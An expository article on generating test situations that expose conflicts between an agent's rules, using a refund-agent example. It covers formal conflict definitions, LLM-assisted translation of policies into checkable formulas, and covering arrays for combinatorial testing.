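# Generating test situations that expose conflicts between an agent's rules

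## What a conflict between rules is and why it can stay hidden

Organisations that deploy an agent, such as a care robot, a telephone exchange or a chatbot, usually give it rules. Even if each rule is sensible, the rules conflict if there is a situation in which nothing the agent can do will obey them all. Engineers can wait for a conflict to appear in use, or they can construct such a situation beforehand as a test case and fix the rules while that is still easy. The methods for constructing these situations come from software testing, formal logic, requirements engineering (the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should do) and, more recently, work with language models.

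A small example will serve throughout. A shop runs a refund agent, a program that talks with customers and can pay money back. It has four rules:

- **R1.** If a customer asks for a refund and the purchase is at most 30 days old, pay in this conversation.
- **R2.** If the account carries a fraud flag, pay nothing in this conversation and pass the case to a human reviewer.
- **R3.** If you pass a case on, tell the customer the true reason.
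- **R4.** If the account carries a fraud flag, do not reveal the flag.

### The parts of a conflict

A *rule* has a *trigger*, the condition under which it applies, and a *response*, what the agent must or must not do when the trigger holds. R1's trigger has two parts, the request and the age of the purchase, and its response is payment. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) write rules for care robots and similar machines in nearly the same form, with "when" before the trigger, "then" before the response, and an optional "unless" for exceptions.

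A *situation* is the facts the agent faces, including relevant history: the date of the purchase, the flag, what the customer has written, and what the agent has already done. It excludes the agent's next actions. Feng and colleagues also exclude these, because they want to show that trouble follows however the system responds from that point on.

Suppose a customer bought a kettle nine days ago and asks for a refund, and the account has a fraud flag. R1 requires the agent to pay the refund in this conversation, and R2 forbids it. This situation is a *witness*, a concrete case that demonstrates a conflict. The conflict disappears if any one of the three facts changes. If the customer bought the kettle 45 days ago, R1 does not apply; if the account has no flag, R2 does not apply; and if the customer asks only how to descale the kettle, no refund is due. Three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations,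 and R1 and R2 conflict in exactly one of them.

In general, a set of rules conflicts if there is a possible situation in which all the triggers hold and no available action satisfies every response, and no priority or exception settles the matter. Leaving priorities aside for the moment, and writing E(s) for "situation s can occur", T for a trigger and Q for a response, the condition is:

∃s [ E(s) ∧ T₁(s) ∧ … ∧ Tₙ(s) ∧ ¬∃a ( Q₁(s, a) ∧ … ∧ Qₙ(s, a) ) ]

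Here a stands for any action the agent could take in s, and E(s) is an *environment constraint*, a formal statement of what is possible in the agent's world. Without E(s), a program could report a conflict in an impossible situation, such as one where the shop has recorded next week's date for the sale of a kettle. A report is a *spurious witness* if its situation is impossible or if the agent could obey every rule in it.

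The last part of the formula is the hardest to satisfy because it excludes every action, including ones nobody thought of when writing the rules. This is why the words "in this conversation" matter in R1 and R2. If R1 were "pay within five days", the agent could pass the kettle case to the reviewer, pay nothing for now, and still meet the deadline if the reviewer cleared the account in time.

The formula also explains why the conflict between R1 and R2 can go unnoticed for years. A reader who asks whether the agent can obey both rules will think of an ordinary customer and correctly answer yes. A program that looks for one case in which all the rules hold will give the same answer. The conflict shows only if someone asks whether there is a situation in which the rules cannot all hold, and in a shop where few accounts carry flags, ordinary traffic will seldom produce one.

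The same thing happens in carefully written rules. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) examines the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its language models should behave. One principle is that the model, when transforming a user's text, should change only what the user asked it to change. Another is that code meant for use should normally run without syntax errors. These principles conflict when a user supplies code with a syntax error and asks for explanatory comments, with only code in the reply. The model can either leave the error in place, which breaks the second principle, or correct it, which breaks the first. The two principles are in different sections of a long document, and neither is faulty by itself.

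### Three rules that conflict although no two of them do

Xie and colleagues define inconsistency for two rules at a time. That is enough for R1 and R2, but the refund agent has a second conflict which no comparison of pairs will find. Take any account with a fraud flag, and assume that the flag is the true reason for passing the case on. R2 makes the agent pass the case on. Doing so triggers R3, and the agent must now tell the customer about the flag, which R4 forbids. Take away any one of the three rules and the agent has a way out:

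| Rules in force | What the agent can do when the account carries a flag |
|---|---|
| R2 and R3 | Pay nothing, pass the case on, tell the customer about the flag |
| R2 and R4 | Pay nothing, pass the case on, give no reason |
| R3 and R4 | Keep the case and say nothing about the flag |
| R2, R3 and R4 | Nothing that obeys all three |

A manager who checks all six pairs among the four rules will therefore find the conflict between R1 and R2, add an exception to R1, and think the work is done. The other conflict remains, and it is more common because it doesn't require a refund request or a recent purchase.

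The conflict is hard to see because something the agent does triggers R3, so the trigger is part of the action a in the formula, not the situation s. An action obeys R3 if it leaves the case where it is, or if it passes the case on and gives the reason. R2 rules out the first option, and R4 rules out the second.

R3 and R4 are compatible only until the agent acts. Once it has passed a flagged case on without explaining why, R3 and R4 conflict even without R2, because the agent can no longer take the action that would have avoided the conflict. The example therefore counts only situations at the start of a conversation, before the agent has passed anything on. Whether a conflict involves two rules or three can depend on such a choice, so anyone who counts conflicts has to state it.

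### Conflicts at every trigger and conflicts in some situations

A rule has what Feng and colleagues call a *vacuous conflict* if the agent can obey the whole set of rules only if nothing ever triggers that rule. In their example, a dressing robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the patient is underdressed. A second rule forbids the robot from opening them for 40 minutes after any request. Every request that triggers the first rule also triggers the second, and the robot cannot then obey both. The second rule does not have a vacuous conflict, because the robot can obey both rules if the patient is underdressed.

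A *situational conflict* arises only under particular circumstances, which may include the timing of past events. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, and must keep them closed for 30 minutes after a request to open them (an artificial rule that Feng and colleagues use for illustration). The robot calls for support at minute 1, so its deadline is minute 41. If a request arrives at minute 11 and the curtains are still closed, the ban also lasts until minute 41, and the robot cannot obey both rules. If the request had come at minute 5, the ban would have ended at minute 35, before the deadline. Feng and colleagues also require that the history contain no earlier breach of the rules, so a situation the agent got into by breaking a rule does not count as an example of a conflict.

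In the shop, R1 and R2 conflict situationally. Among R2, R3 and R4, however, R2 and R4 fail at every trigger, while R3 fails only when the agent passes the case on because of a flag. If the agent passes a case from an unflagged account on because the customer wants to speak to a person, it can say so without breaking any rule.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives an abstract case in which both kinds occur together. Event A requires B within five hours, B requires C within five hours, and A forbids C for ten hours. With all three rules in force, every occurrence of A leads to a breach. The last two rules can also conflict without the first. If A happens at hour 1 and B happens at hour 2 for an unrelated reason, C is due by hour 7 but forbidden until hour 11.

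Any test that triggers a vacuously conflicting rule will expose the problem, provided the tester checks all the responses, but a test exposes a situational conflict only if it includes the right combination of facts and sometimes the right sequence of events.

### Settled tensions and disobedient agents

Many pairs of rules favor different actions without being in conflict, because another part of the rules determines which one takes priority. The shop could add "unless the account carries a fraud flag" to R1, or declare that R2 takes priority over R1. The kettle customer's case would still involve a tension, but the agent would know what to do, so the case would no longer be a witness.

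The Model Spec ranks its sections in levels of authority, and a principle from a higher level prevails over one from a lower level. Xie and colleagues therefore look for inconsistencies only between rules on the same level, and even there they check whether exceptions or worked examples elsewhere in the text resolve the problem. A language model that simply read the whole document and reported conflicts mistakenly included some that the text already resolves. For example, it reported a conflict between a permission to transform text and the prohibitions on certain content, although the permission explicitly covers output that would otherwise be restricted.

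One conflict that remained after their review concerns legal omissions. The model should comply with applicable local law and must tell the user when it leaves something out for legal reasons. A local law might require the omission and forbid any mention of it. Both principles are on the same level, and the text doesn't otherwise rank them.

A conflict is a defect in the rules, which is different from an agent's failure to follow them. If the refund agent pays a flagged customer for a purchase 45 days old, it breaks R2 when it could have obeyed every rule about payment, so the agent is at fault. If it pays the kettle customer, it also breaks R2, but refusing would break R1, so nobody can tell from the breach alone whether the agent follows rules well.

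Behaviour is an unreliable guide to defects for the same reason. When several language models answer the same request differently, the cause may be a conflict in their rules, but Xie and colleagues point out that it may equally be a difference in training or ability. Conversely, if every model resolves a conflict the same way, there is no disagreement to observe and the defect stays in the text. A refund agent that always refuses flagged customers would look consistent in testing even though R1 and R2 still conflict.

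### From telephone features to boundary conditions

Telephone engineers met the problem first. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) explains that computer-controlled switches made it possible in the 1960s to sell subscribers optional features on top of the basic call. Engineers have regarded interactions between these features as an important problem since the early 1980s, according to *About Feature Interaction*, an overview on Zave's website. The standard example is call waiting, which lets the subscriber take a second call, and call forwarding when busy, which sends that call elsewhere. *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems* (Turner and Magill, 2013) notes that the two conflict only when the subscriber is on the phone and another call arrives.

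Such conflicts went unnoticed largely because developers usually built and tested each feature in isolation. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature Interaction*, describe one that even the customers could hardly have foreseen, because the two features belong to different people who may not know what the other has ordered. Subscriber A blocks outgoing calls to C, and subscriber B forwards calls to C when busy. If A calls B while B is busy, the exchange must either connect A to C despite A's block or fail to forward the call despite B's instruction.

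Even a modest set of features produced many interactions. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, found specified interactions in 20 of the 28 possible pairs of eight common features, 37 interactions in all. Kawauchi and Ohta (2004), in *An Algorithm for Detecting 3-Way Feature Interactions*, detected 82 interactions among three features at once in a set of 12 telephone services. An interaction is any way in which one feature changes the effect of another, so these are not counts of conflicts in the sense used here. Zave insists that some interactions are useful, such as when two features handle a busy line and the one with the higher priority wins. That is a settled tension, although someone who read only the description of the losing feature would still expect something the subscriber will not get.

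Requirements engineers approached the question through the goals that different people set for a planned system. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, studied a weaker and frequent form of conflict that they called *divergence*. Divergent goals contradict each other only under particular circumstances, and a description of those circumstances is called a *boundary condition*.

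*Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to compute boundary conditions automatically and illustrates them with a pump in a mine. The pump must be on when the water is high and off when there is methane in the mine. These goals conflict only when the water is high and methane is present at the same time, and this combination is the boundary condition. The paper's definition of a boundary condition has three requirements. Given the known facts about the domain, the goals must be impossible to satisfy together when the condition holds. If one drops any single goal, the rest must be satisfiable under the same condition. Finally, the condition may not simply be the negation of the goals, since "the goals are not all met" would explain nothing.

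The second clause fits the refund agent well. For R2, R3 and R4, the boundary condition is that the account carries a flag, and dropping any one of the three rules removes the conflict. For R1 and R2, the condition is a refund request for a recent purchase on a flagged account. A boundary condition describes a class of situations, and the customer with the nine-day-old kettle is one example. Engineers can find such examples automatically with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula with numbers and other data types, or proves that none exist.

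## Turning written rules into conditions a program can check

A solver works on formulas, so a person or a language model must first translate the refund agent's English rules. The solver then checks only the translation. If the formulas differ from what the shop meant, the solver may produce a witness for a conflict that is not in the written rules, or miss one that is.

### The refund rules as formulas

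The translator first names the facts and actions that the rules mention. Let *asked* be true if the customer has asked for a refund, *age* be the number of days since the purchase, and *flag* be true if the account carries a fraud flag. The actions are *pay*, *pass* (hand the case to a reviewer), *tell* (give the customer the true reason) and *reveal* (disclose the flag). Each is true if the agent does it at any point in the conversation. The rules then become:

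- **R1.** asked ∧ age ≤ 30 → pay
- **R2.** flag → ¬pay ∧ pass
- **R3.** pass → tell
- **R4.** flag → ¬reveal

The formulas preserve the conflict over the nine-day-old kettle, but they also settle several points that the English left open:

| Wording | Choice in the formulas | Another reading | What would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at most 30 days old" | Days since the purchase | Days since delivery | R1 would cover a kettle bought 33 days ago and delivered 29 days ago |
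| "pay" | A yes-or-no action | An amount of money | Someone must decide whether half the price satisfies R1 |
| "asks for a refund" | A known fact | A judgement about the customer's words | "This kettle is useless" might trigger R1 |
| "do not reveal the flag" | Disclosing it outright | Giving any hint | Silence about the reason might break R4 |

How "reveal" is read also affects how many rules a conflict involves. If the agent explains itself to everyone except flagged customers, its silence is a hint that a customer is flagged. Under the stricter reading, which counts hints as revealing, R2 and R4 could then conflict without R3.

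The formulas also ignore order, because each action has one truth value for the whole conversation. Paying and then passing the case on is therefore represented the same way as passing it on and then paying. This causes no problems for these four rules, but a rule such as "check the stock before ordering" needs a separate variable for each step.

The arrow also needs care, because as a statement of fact R1 would mean that the agent always pays when a recent buyer asks, which is false of any agent that breaks the rule. People can violate obligations, and *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) gives the example of an unpaid parking fine. The arrow causes no error in a search for conflicts, because the formulas describe only obedient behaviour and the search checks whether any such behaviour exists.

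### Relations that the rule writers took for granted

Suppose a solver receives R2, R3 and R4 for a flagged account and looks for a way to obey them. It finds one: *pay* false, *pass* true, *tell* true, *reveal* false. In English, the agent gives the customer the true reason without disclosing the flag. That is impossible if the flag is the reason, but to the solver *tell* and *reveal* are unrelated names. The translator has to add the missing knowledge as an environment constraint:

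flag ∧ pass ∧ tell → reveal

The solver can find the conflict among the three rules only if this fifth line is included, which nobody at the shop would have thought worth writing down.

RAINCOAT, Feng and colleagues' method for writing and checking rules with help from a language model, addresses this gap. In one example, a low battery triggers one rule that mutes notifications and another that sends the user a warning. A muted device cannot deliver the warning, but a solver reports no conflict until someone specifies that the two actions exclude each other. GPT-4 suggested this relation when asked.

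RAINCOAT gives the model a list of the events and facts that the rules mention, with a definition and an example of each kind of relation. For each pair of events, the model checks whether one always includes the other, whether they can never happen at the same time, whether one always comes first, and whether they are the same. For each pair of facts, it checks whether one implies or excludes the other. The model must write a justification before each answer, which seemed to make its answers more consistent. Feng and colleagues also tried asking for confidence scores, but the numbers were arbitrary and changed between runs.

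A filter then removes contradictions. If the model has answered both that event A always includes event B at the same moment and that A happens before B, an inference rule shows that the second answer makes the first false, and the filter drops the first. When the inference rules produce a positive relation that the model had not given, the program asks the model to confirm it. The process must end because negative answers override positive ones and the program never restores a rejected relation. The filter does not catch false answers that are consistent with each other, so people have to review what remains.

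Feng and colleagues tested this on nine existing sets of rules, for systems such as a hospital triage robot and a forest-protection robot. The model suggested 103 relations, and a panel with an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist accepted 53 by majority. It accepted 15 of 20 for the triage robot but only 6 of 25 for a car that gives way to emergency vehicles. With the accepted relations added, the solver found 13 problems that an earlier checker had missed because it treated all names as independent. Six were vacuous conflicts, five of them in the triage robot's rules, and seven were redundant rules. The panel judged all 13 relevant, though its members co-authored the paper. The test did not measure how many true relations the model missed.

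The review matters because about half the suggestions were wrong, and a false exclusion between two compatible actions would give the solver a conflict that does not exist. Reviewing each set took only 4 to 30 minutes.

RAINCOAT would still struggle with the refund agent. It automatically looks for relations between two events or between two facts, but the shop's missing line connects a fact with three actions. A careful reviewer would reject the simpler relation "telling the reason reveals the flag" because it is false for an unflagged customer who only wanted to speak to a person.

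### Comparing two translations of the same manual

Background relations fill gaps in a translation but do not show whether the existing formulas are right. One way to check the formulas is to translate the same text twice and compare the results. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates this for procedural manuals. Its aim is to test whether agents follow a manual, not whether the manual contradicts itself, but both tasks depend on a correct translation.

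MANTRA splits a manual into passages and has a language model mark which ones refer to each other. It then samples a region of two to four passages, preferring those it has used least. The model writes four scenarios for each region, with exact names and amounts. For each scenario, the model also writes checks on the agent's *trace*, the sequence of tool calls it makes. A check can require a call, forbid one, or fix the order of two calls. Separately, the model turns the same passages into a *world model*, which lists when the agent may use each tool and what each use changes.

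The SMT solver Z3 compares the checks with the world model in both directions. It first searches for a trace that passes every check but breaks a condition in the world model. Such a trace suggests that the checks are too weak or the world model is too strict. Then, for each check, it searches for a trace that only that check rejects. Such a trace suggests that the check is too strict.

In one scenario, a monitor was in stock. The checks required the agent to look up the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, but did not specify which came first. The world model allowed the assignment only after the look-up. Z3 returned a trace with the assignment first, and a repair step added the missing ordering requirement to the checks.

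A language model decides which side to change, and MANTRA repeats the comparison for at most five rounds. Proving that no mismatch exists takes much longer with longer traces, so Z3 checks only traces of up to 16 calls and misses any mismatch that needs more.

MANTRA generated 703 scenarios across six domains, from airline bookings to cabin safety, and 297 passed the comparison. Anand and colleagues discarded the other 406 (58%), which would have needed more rounds or a human reviewer. They read all 297 that passed and removed 12, leaving a benchmark of 285 tasks. The pass rate depended heavily on the model. In one run with a smaller open model, only 11 of 48 scenarios passed, even after 13 rounds.

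The discarded scenarios may be the most interesting to anyone looking for conflicts. Anand and colleagues observed that unresolved cases came mainly from ambiguity in the manual, so the benchmark over-represents passages that are easy to translate. The repair loop could also erase a real conflict. In the kettle customer's case, the checks might both require and forbid payment. No trace passes both checks, so the first search finds nothing wrong. The second search flags at least one of them as too strict, and the language model may then delete it.

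Six models attempted each of the 285 tasks five times, and none complied reliably. On the 31 telecom tasks, GPT-5.4-mini followed the manual in 56.8% of attempts, and it did so in all five attempts on 45.2% of the tasks. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 58% were for required calls that the agent never made, often look-ups such as checking the inventory, and only 2% were for calls made in the wrong order. The agents ran on small models, so stronger ones may do much better.

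Agreement between the checks and the world model suggests that both are correct but does not prove it. The same language model wrote both from the same passages, so it can make the same mistake twice or lack the same information. Anand and colleagues found no case in which it had invented the same detail in both. But in one medical scenario, a diabetic patient needed insulin or food high in glucose, and a check accepted only cookies. The manual listed other suitable foods in a passage outside the sample, so the comparison did not show that the check should allow them.

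### Rules that cannot work with the agent's tools

Some translation errors can be found without comparing two translations, because the resulting rule could never work with the agent's tools. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns a written policy into a gate that allows or blocks each tool call an agent proposes. A language model drafts the rules, and the program checks each draft against the tool descriptions and two hand-made tables, one listing which tools can satisfy a condition and the other which inputs a condition reads. These checks use neither a solver nor a language model.

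A retail policy required the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The draft rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two that look up a user by email or by name and postcode. The agent could authenticate users only with those two tools, so no customer could have got past the first step. The program removed the two tools from the blocked list and kept the rest of the rule.

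Yu and colleagues counted such defects in the drafts for two customer-service policies:

| Defect in the draft rule | Airline (79 drafts) | Retail (53 drafts) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a tool needed to satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Demands user confirmation for mere look-ups | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an input that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Sets a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
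| Covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| All structural defects | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues kept a set of drafts fixed and turned the checks off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never work. With the checks on, every rule could work.

These defects would also mislead a search for conflicts. An agent could obey the faulty login rule by doing nothing, but the rule clashes with any other rule that requires a tool call. A solver would report all those clashes, and every witness would be spurious because the sentence in the policy is sensible.

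The program checks one rule at a time, so it does not replace a search for conflicts. Yu and colleagues note that two rules can each pass but together block the agent, if one restricts the tool needed to satisfy the other. They wrote a file with two such rules, and the gate loaded it without reporting an error.

### Formulas that work but mean something else

A rule can be compatible with the agent's tools and still misstate the policy. One telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The draft rule instead forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations that had ended successfully, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests.

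An error in an airline example was harder to catch. From the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the program derived a ban on every use of the tool that updates flights. The same tool also changes the cabin class, which the policy allows even for basic economy. Yu and colleagues compared the derived rules with a hand-written set, but both contained the same mistake, so the comparison didn't reveal it. They found it by having a language model judge the blocked calls against the full policy and then examining the disagreements.

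Writing the formulas by hand does not guarantee that they are correct. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four such checks for an airline agent. One check was right in all 161 of its interventions, but another was right in only 5% of its interventions.

Language models now make few grammatical mistakes in formal languages. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that over 90% of the formulas they write in a common logic for sequences of events are well formed. But it found no study with a rate of errors in meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks. Having another model check the output helps only partly. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for invented, mistranslated and omitted premises. The researchers reviewed 50 of its verdicts by hand and found six subtle errors it had missed, such as one condition substituted for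 another.

Translating a formula back into English helps test whether it matches the original rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) requires a translation to represent every relevant sentence of a policy and to contain only rules that the policy justifies. To test the second requirement, a model that has not read the original sentence describes the formula in plain language, and the pipeline compares this description with the original. For the overdue-bill rule, the model would write "do not request payment while a bill is overdue", and the reversal would be obvious.

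### "May", "should" and open-ended terms

A broader objection is that formulas lose part of what rules mean even when the translator makes no mistake. R1 to R4 contain only firm duties and bans, but many rules use weaker words. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports that an early prompt led a model to turn permission to close a complaint with the consumer's consent into an obligation to close it. Such an error can create conflicts that the original rules don't contain. Suppose the shop's agent may refund the delivery charge to anyone who complains. If the translator writes "must", a solver will find a clash with R2 for flagged accounts, although the agent could obey both original rules by not giving the refund.

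A richer language solves this problem. *PolicyKG* (2026) uses separate operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, so "may close" and "must close" become different formulas. "Should" is harder to translate. For example, the Model Spec's principle that code should normally run without syntax errors has no exact yes-or-no equivalent. Dropping "normally" makes the rule clash with any request for a deliberately broken example, while leaving out the whole principle hides the real conflict over adding comments to faulty code.

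Open-ended terms are hard to turn into checks, even in practical manuals. The cabin-safety manual in MANTRA's benchmark advises crews not to tell passengers about bomb threats, and the agent has a tool for making announcements. Anand and colleagues could not express this rule as a check on tool calls. Banning all announcements would be far too broad, and the agent could get around a ban on a particular sentence by rewording it.

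Narrow operational rules lose much less than broad principles when they are turned into conditions a program can check. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can decide from the current database and the details of the proposed call. Almost all of R1 can be decided this way once someone has determined that the customer wants a refund. Even so, NOMOS drew draft rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Because the Model Spec contains broad principles, Xie and colleagues check it in ordinary language instead.

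A formula can also use an open-ended term without defining it. In the refund example, *reveal* is just a name, and the solver needs only the line that connects it to *tell*. But it is still hard to decide whether a particular sentence from the agent reveals the flag. The conflict between R1 and R2 depends on a request, a date, a flag and a payment, most of which the shop can look up. The conflict among R2, R3 and R4 also depends on what counts as a true reason. The people who wrote the rules would have to decide whether "our security team needs to look at this" satisfies R3 without breaking R4.

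## Covering arrays: testing every small combination of conditions

A tester can look for conflicts without formulas by listing the facts that matter to the refund agent and trying different combinations of them. The three yes-or-no facts in the kettle case give only eight situations, but a larger shop might track 40 such facts, which give 2⁴⁰ situations, about 1.1 trillion. A covering array is a much shorter list of situations that includes every small combination of facts at least once.

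A *factor* is a feature that the test plan varies, such as whether the account carries a flag. A *covering array* is a table with one column for each factor and one row for each test. It has *strength* t if, for every choice of t factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. Testers usually call strength 2 "pairwise". *IPOG*, by Lei, Kacker and colleagues, gives the smallest useful example, which has three two-valued factors and the rows 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two columns contain 00, 01, 10 and 11, so four of the eight possible rows cover every pair of values.

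### How few rows are enough

A covering array saves tests because each row covers many pairs at once. A row that sets 40 factors covers 780 pairs of values. There are 3,120 pairs to cover, four for each pair of factors, so four rows would be enough if no pair were repeated. Some repetition is unavoidable, and the minimum is nine rows.

For k two-valued factors at strength 2, the minimum is the smallest N for which

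C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) ≥ k

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n, and the brackets mean rounding up. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, credit this result to Rényi, to Katona, and to Kleitman and Spencer, who published it in the early 1970s. With eight rows the left side is C(7, 4) = 35, too few for 40 factors. With nine it is C(8, 5) = 56.

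Kleitman and Spencer's construction shows why nine rows are enough. The first row is all ones. Each column has three more ones in the remaining eight rows, and no two columns use the same set of three rows. There are 56 such sets, so the table can have up to 56 columns. Any two columns both have a one in the first row, which gives the pair 11. Their sets of three rows differ, so each column has a one in some row where the other has a zero, which gives 10 and 01. Together the two sets occupy at most six of the eight rows, and both columns have a zero in the rows left over, which gives 00. The other half of the theorem, that eight rows are not enough, is harder to prove.

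The minimum rises very slowly. Ten factors need six rows, and 1,000 factors need 14.

For higher strengths, and for factors with more than two values, an argument with random rows gives an upper bound. Suppose each of k factors has v values and someone fills in N rows at random. A particular combination of t values turns up in a given row with probability 1/vᵗ, so all N rows miss it with probability (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ. There are C(k, t) · vᵗ combinations, and the expected number that the table misses is therefore

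C(k, t) · vᵗ · (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ

If this number is below 1, at least one table misses nothing, because a count of missing combinations can average less than 1 only if it is sometimes 0. Since C(k, t) is at most kᵗ and 1 − x is at most e⁻ˣ, it is enough that

N > t · vᵗ · ln(kv)

The number of factors appears only inside the logarithm, but the strength appears in an exponent. For 40 two-valued factors, the exact expression gives these figures:

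| Strength | Rows that certainly suffice | Rows that no array can do without |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 4 |
| 3 | 85 | 8 |
| 4 | 220 | 16 |
| 5 | 532 | 32 |
| 6 | 1,227 | 64 |

The bound is loose, since the true minimum at strength 2 is nine rows. A program can build a table within the bound by always adding the row that covers the most missing combinations, because at every stage some row covers at least the average share of those combinations. Finding the best row is difficult, so practical tools use a good one instead.

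### Building an array one factor at a time

Lei and colleagues' algorithm, IPOG, builds the array one column at a time instead of one row at a time. It starts with all combinations of values for the first t factors. For each further factor, it adds a value to every existing row, choosing the one that covers the most missing combinations (*horizontal growth*). If some combinations are still missing, it adds rows for them (*vertical growth*).

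Take the shop's factors in the order "refund asked", "purchase recent" and "account flagged", with 1 for yes, at strength 2. The first two factors give the rows 00, 01, 10 and 11. The third factor brings eight new pairs to cover, four with each of the earlier factors:

| Existing row | New pairs if flagged = 0 | New pairs if flagged = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2 | 2 | 000 (tie) |
| 01 | 1 | 2 | 011 |
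| 10 | 1 | 2 | 101 |
| 11 | 2 | 0 | 110 |

All eight pairs are now in the table, so no vertical growth is necessary, and the result is the four-row array from the beginning.

A fourth factor could be whether the customer wants to speak to a person. Horizontal growth can turn the rows into 0000, 0111, 1010 and 1101. Two pairs are still missing: an old purchase with a customer who wants a person, and a recent purchase with a customer who doesn't. One row can't contain both pairs, so each needs its own row, –0–1 and –1–0, where a dash means that any value will do. That makes six rows, although by the formula five are enough for four factors. IPOG missed the five-row table because it never changes a value once it is set.

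The method works the same way at higher strengths. Lei and colleagues give an example at strength 3 with three two-valued factors and one three-valued factor. They start from eight rows and add six in vertical growth, for a total of 14 rows instead of the 24 needed to test every full combination.

### Why pairwise tests can miss the kettle customer

Read as situations, the four rows for the shop look like this:

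| Row | Situation | What R1 and R2 demand |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | Old purchase, no flag, no request | Nothing |
| 011 | Recent purchase, flag, no request | Pass on, do not pay |
| 101 | Old purchase, flag, refund request | Pass on, do not pay |
| 110 | Recent purchase, no flag, refund request | Pay |

In each of these four situations, the agent can obey both rules. The kettle customer's situation, 111, is not among them. A tester could run all four tests, correctly report that they cover every pair of values, and still miss the conflict.

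Whether 111 appears can depend on arbitrary choices. IPOG's first step was a tie, and the other choice would have led to 001, 010, 100 and 111, an equally good pairwise array that includes the kettle customer. In the four-factor table, 111 appears if whoever fills in the dashes of the last row chooses ones. Kleitman and Spencer's table always contains 111 because it has a row of ones, but that row also triggers every rule whose conditions are all "yes", so a failure there would be hard to trace to a particular pair of rules.

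A covering array is guaranteed to expose a conflict only if its strength is at least the number of distinct factors in the combined triggers. R1's trigger has two factors and R2's has one, so a test plan needs strength 3. The number of rules does not matter. R2, R3 and R4 conflict whenever the account carries a flag, so strength 1 is enough for them, and rows 011 and 101 both expose the problem. Comparing rules two at a time cannot find this three-rule conflict, but varying the facts reaches it more easily than the conflict between R1 and R2.

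The count must also include facts that take away one of the agent's options, even if they appear in no trigger. For example, if no reviewer is on duty at night, the agent cannot pass a case on, so it cannot obey R2 for a flagged account. This makes the hour a second factor in the conflict, alongside the account's flag. Exceptions also add factors, because an "unless" clause must be false for the conflict to arise.

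The choice of values for each factor matters as much as the strength. "Purchase recent" works as a yes-or-no factor because R1 has a single limit at 30 days. If another rule had a limit at 14 days, the age would need three values: up to 14 days, 15 to 30 days, and more than 30 days. The rules for the dressing robot's curtains are harder to turn into factors. Whether they conflict depends on the time between the call for support and the request to open the curtains. A table that varies the two times separately in coarse steps, such as "early" and "late", could miss the conflict at any strength, so the tester has to think of making the gap itself a factor.

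### Rule triggers as factors

A tester can avoid high strengths by having each column show whether a rule is triggered, instead of showing a fact. Triggering R1 and R2 together then involves only two columns, so any array of strength 2 contains a row that does it, however many facts the two triggers involve. If 40 rules could be triggered independently, nine rows would be enough for every pair to be triggered together at least once.

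Each row then specifies only which triggers are on or off, for example "R1 on, R2 on, R17 off". Somebody still has to find a date, an account and a message that produce that combination. This is easy for the kettle case, but with 40 rules, each row fixes 40 triggers. A person would struggle to find facts that fit them all by hand, so the method needs a program that can construct them.

Some rows will also be impossible. R2 and R4 have the same trigger, so no situation activates one without the other. R3 does not fit the scheme, because its trigger is something the agent does.

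"Off" also covers different situations. R1 is off both when the customer asks for nothing and when the purchase is old, and the array does not require the tester to try both. A more serious problem is that two rules can be triggered together without conflicting, as the two curtain rules can if the request comes early enough. An array of triggers guarantees only that rules apply together, so for a situational conflict, the program that fills in the facts must also look for circumstances in which they clash.

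For rules with short triggers, a middle way is to keep the facts as factors, use a pairwise array, and add by hand the combined trigger of every pair of rules. In the shop, one such trigger would be "refund asked, purchase recent, account flagged". Some generators accept these *must-include* combinations. *SeqTG* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first groups compatible combinations, so that a single row can satisfy several of them, and then fills the rest of each row with pairs that are still missing.

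### Combinations that cannot occur

So far every combination of values has been possible. Suppose the shop also sells to guests, who have no account and so cannot have a fraud flag. If the factors are "refund asked", "guest" and "account flagged", row 011 of the same four-row array is impossible, because it describes a flagged guest who has not asked for a refund.

Deleting that row leaves two pairs that can occur untested, because it was the only row with a guest who does not ask for a refund and the only one with a flagged account and no request. Covering them takes two new rows, 010 and 001, so the array grows from four rows to five. No valid array for these three factors is smaller.

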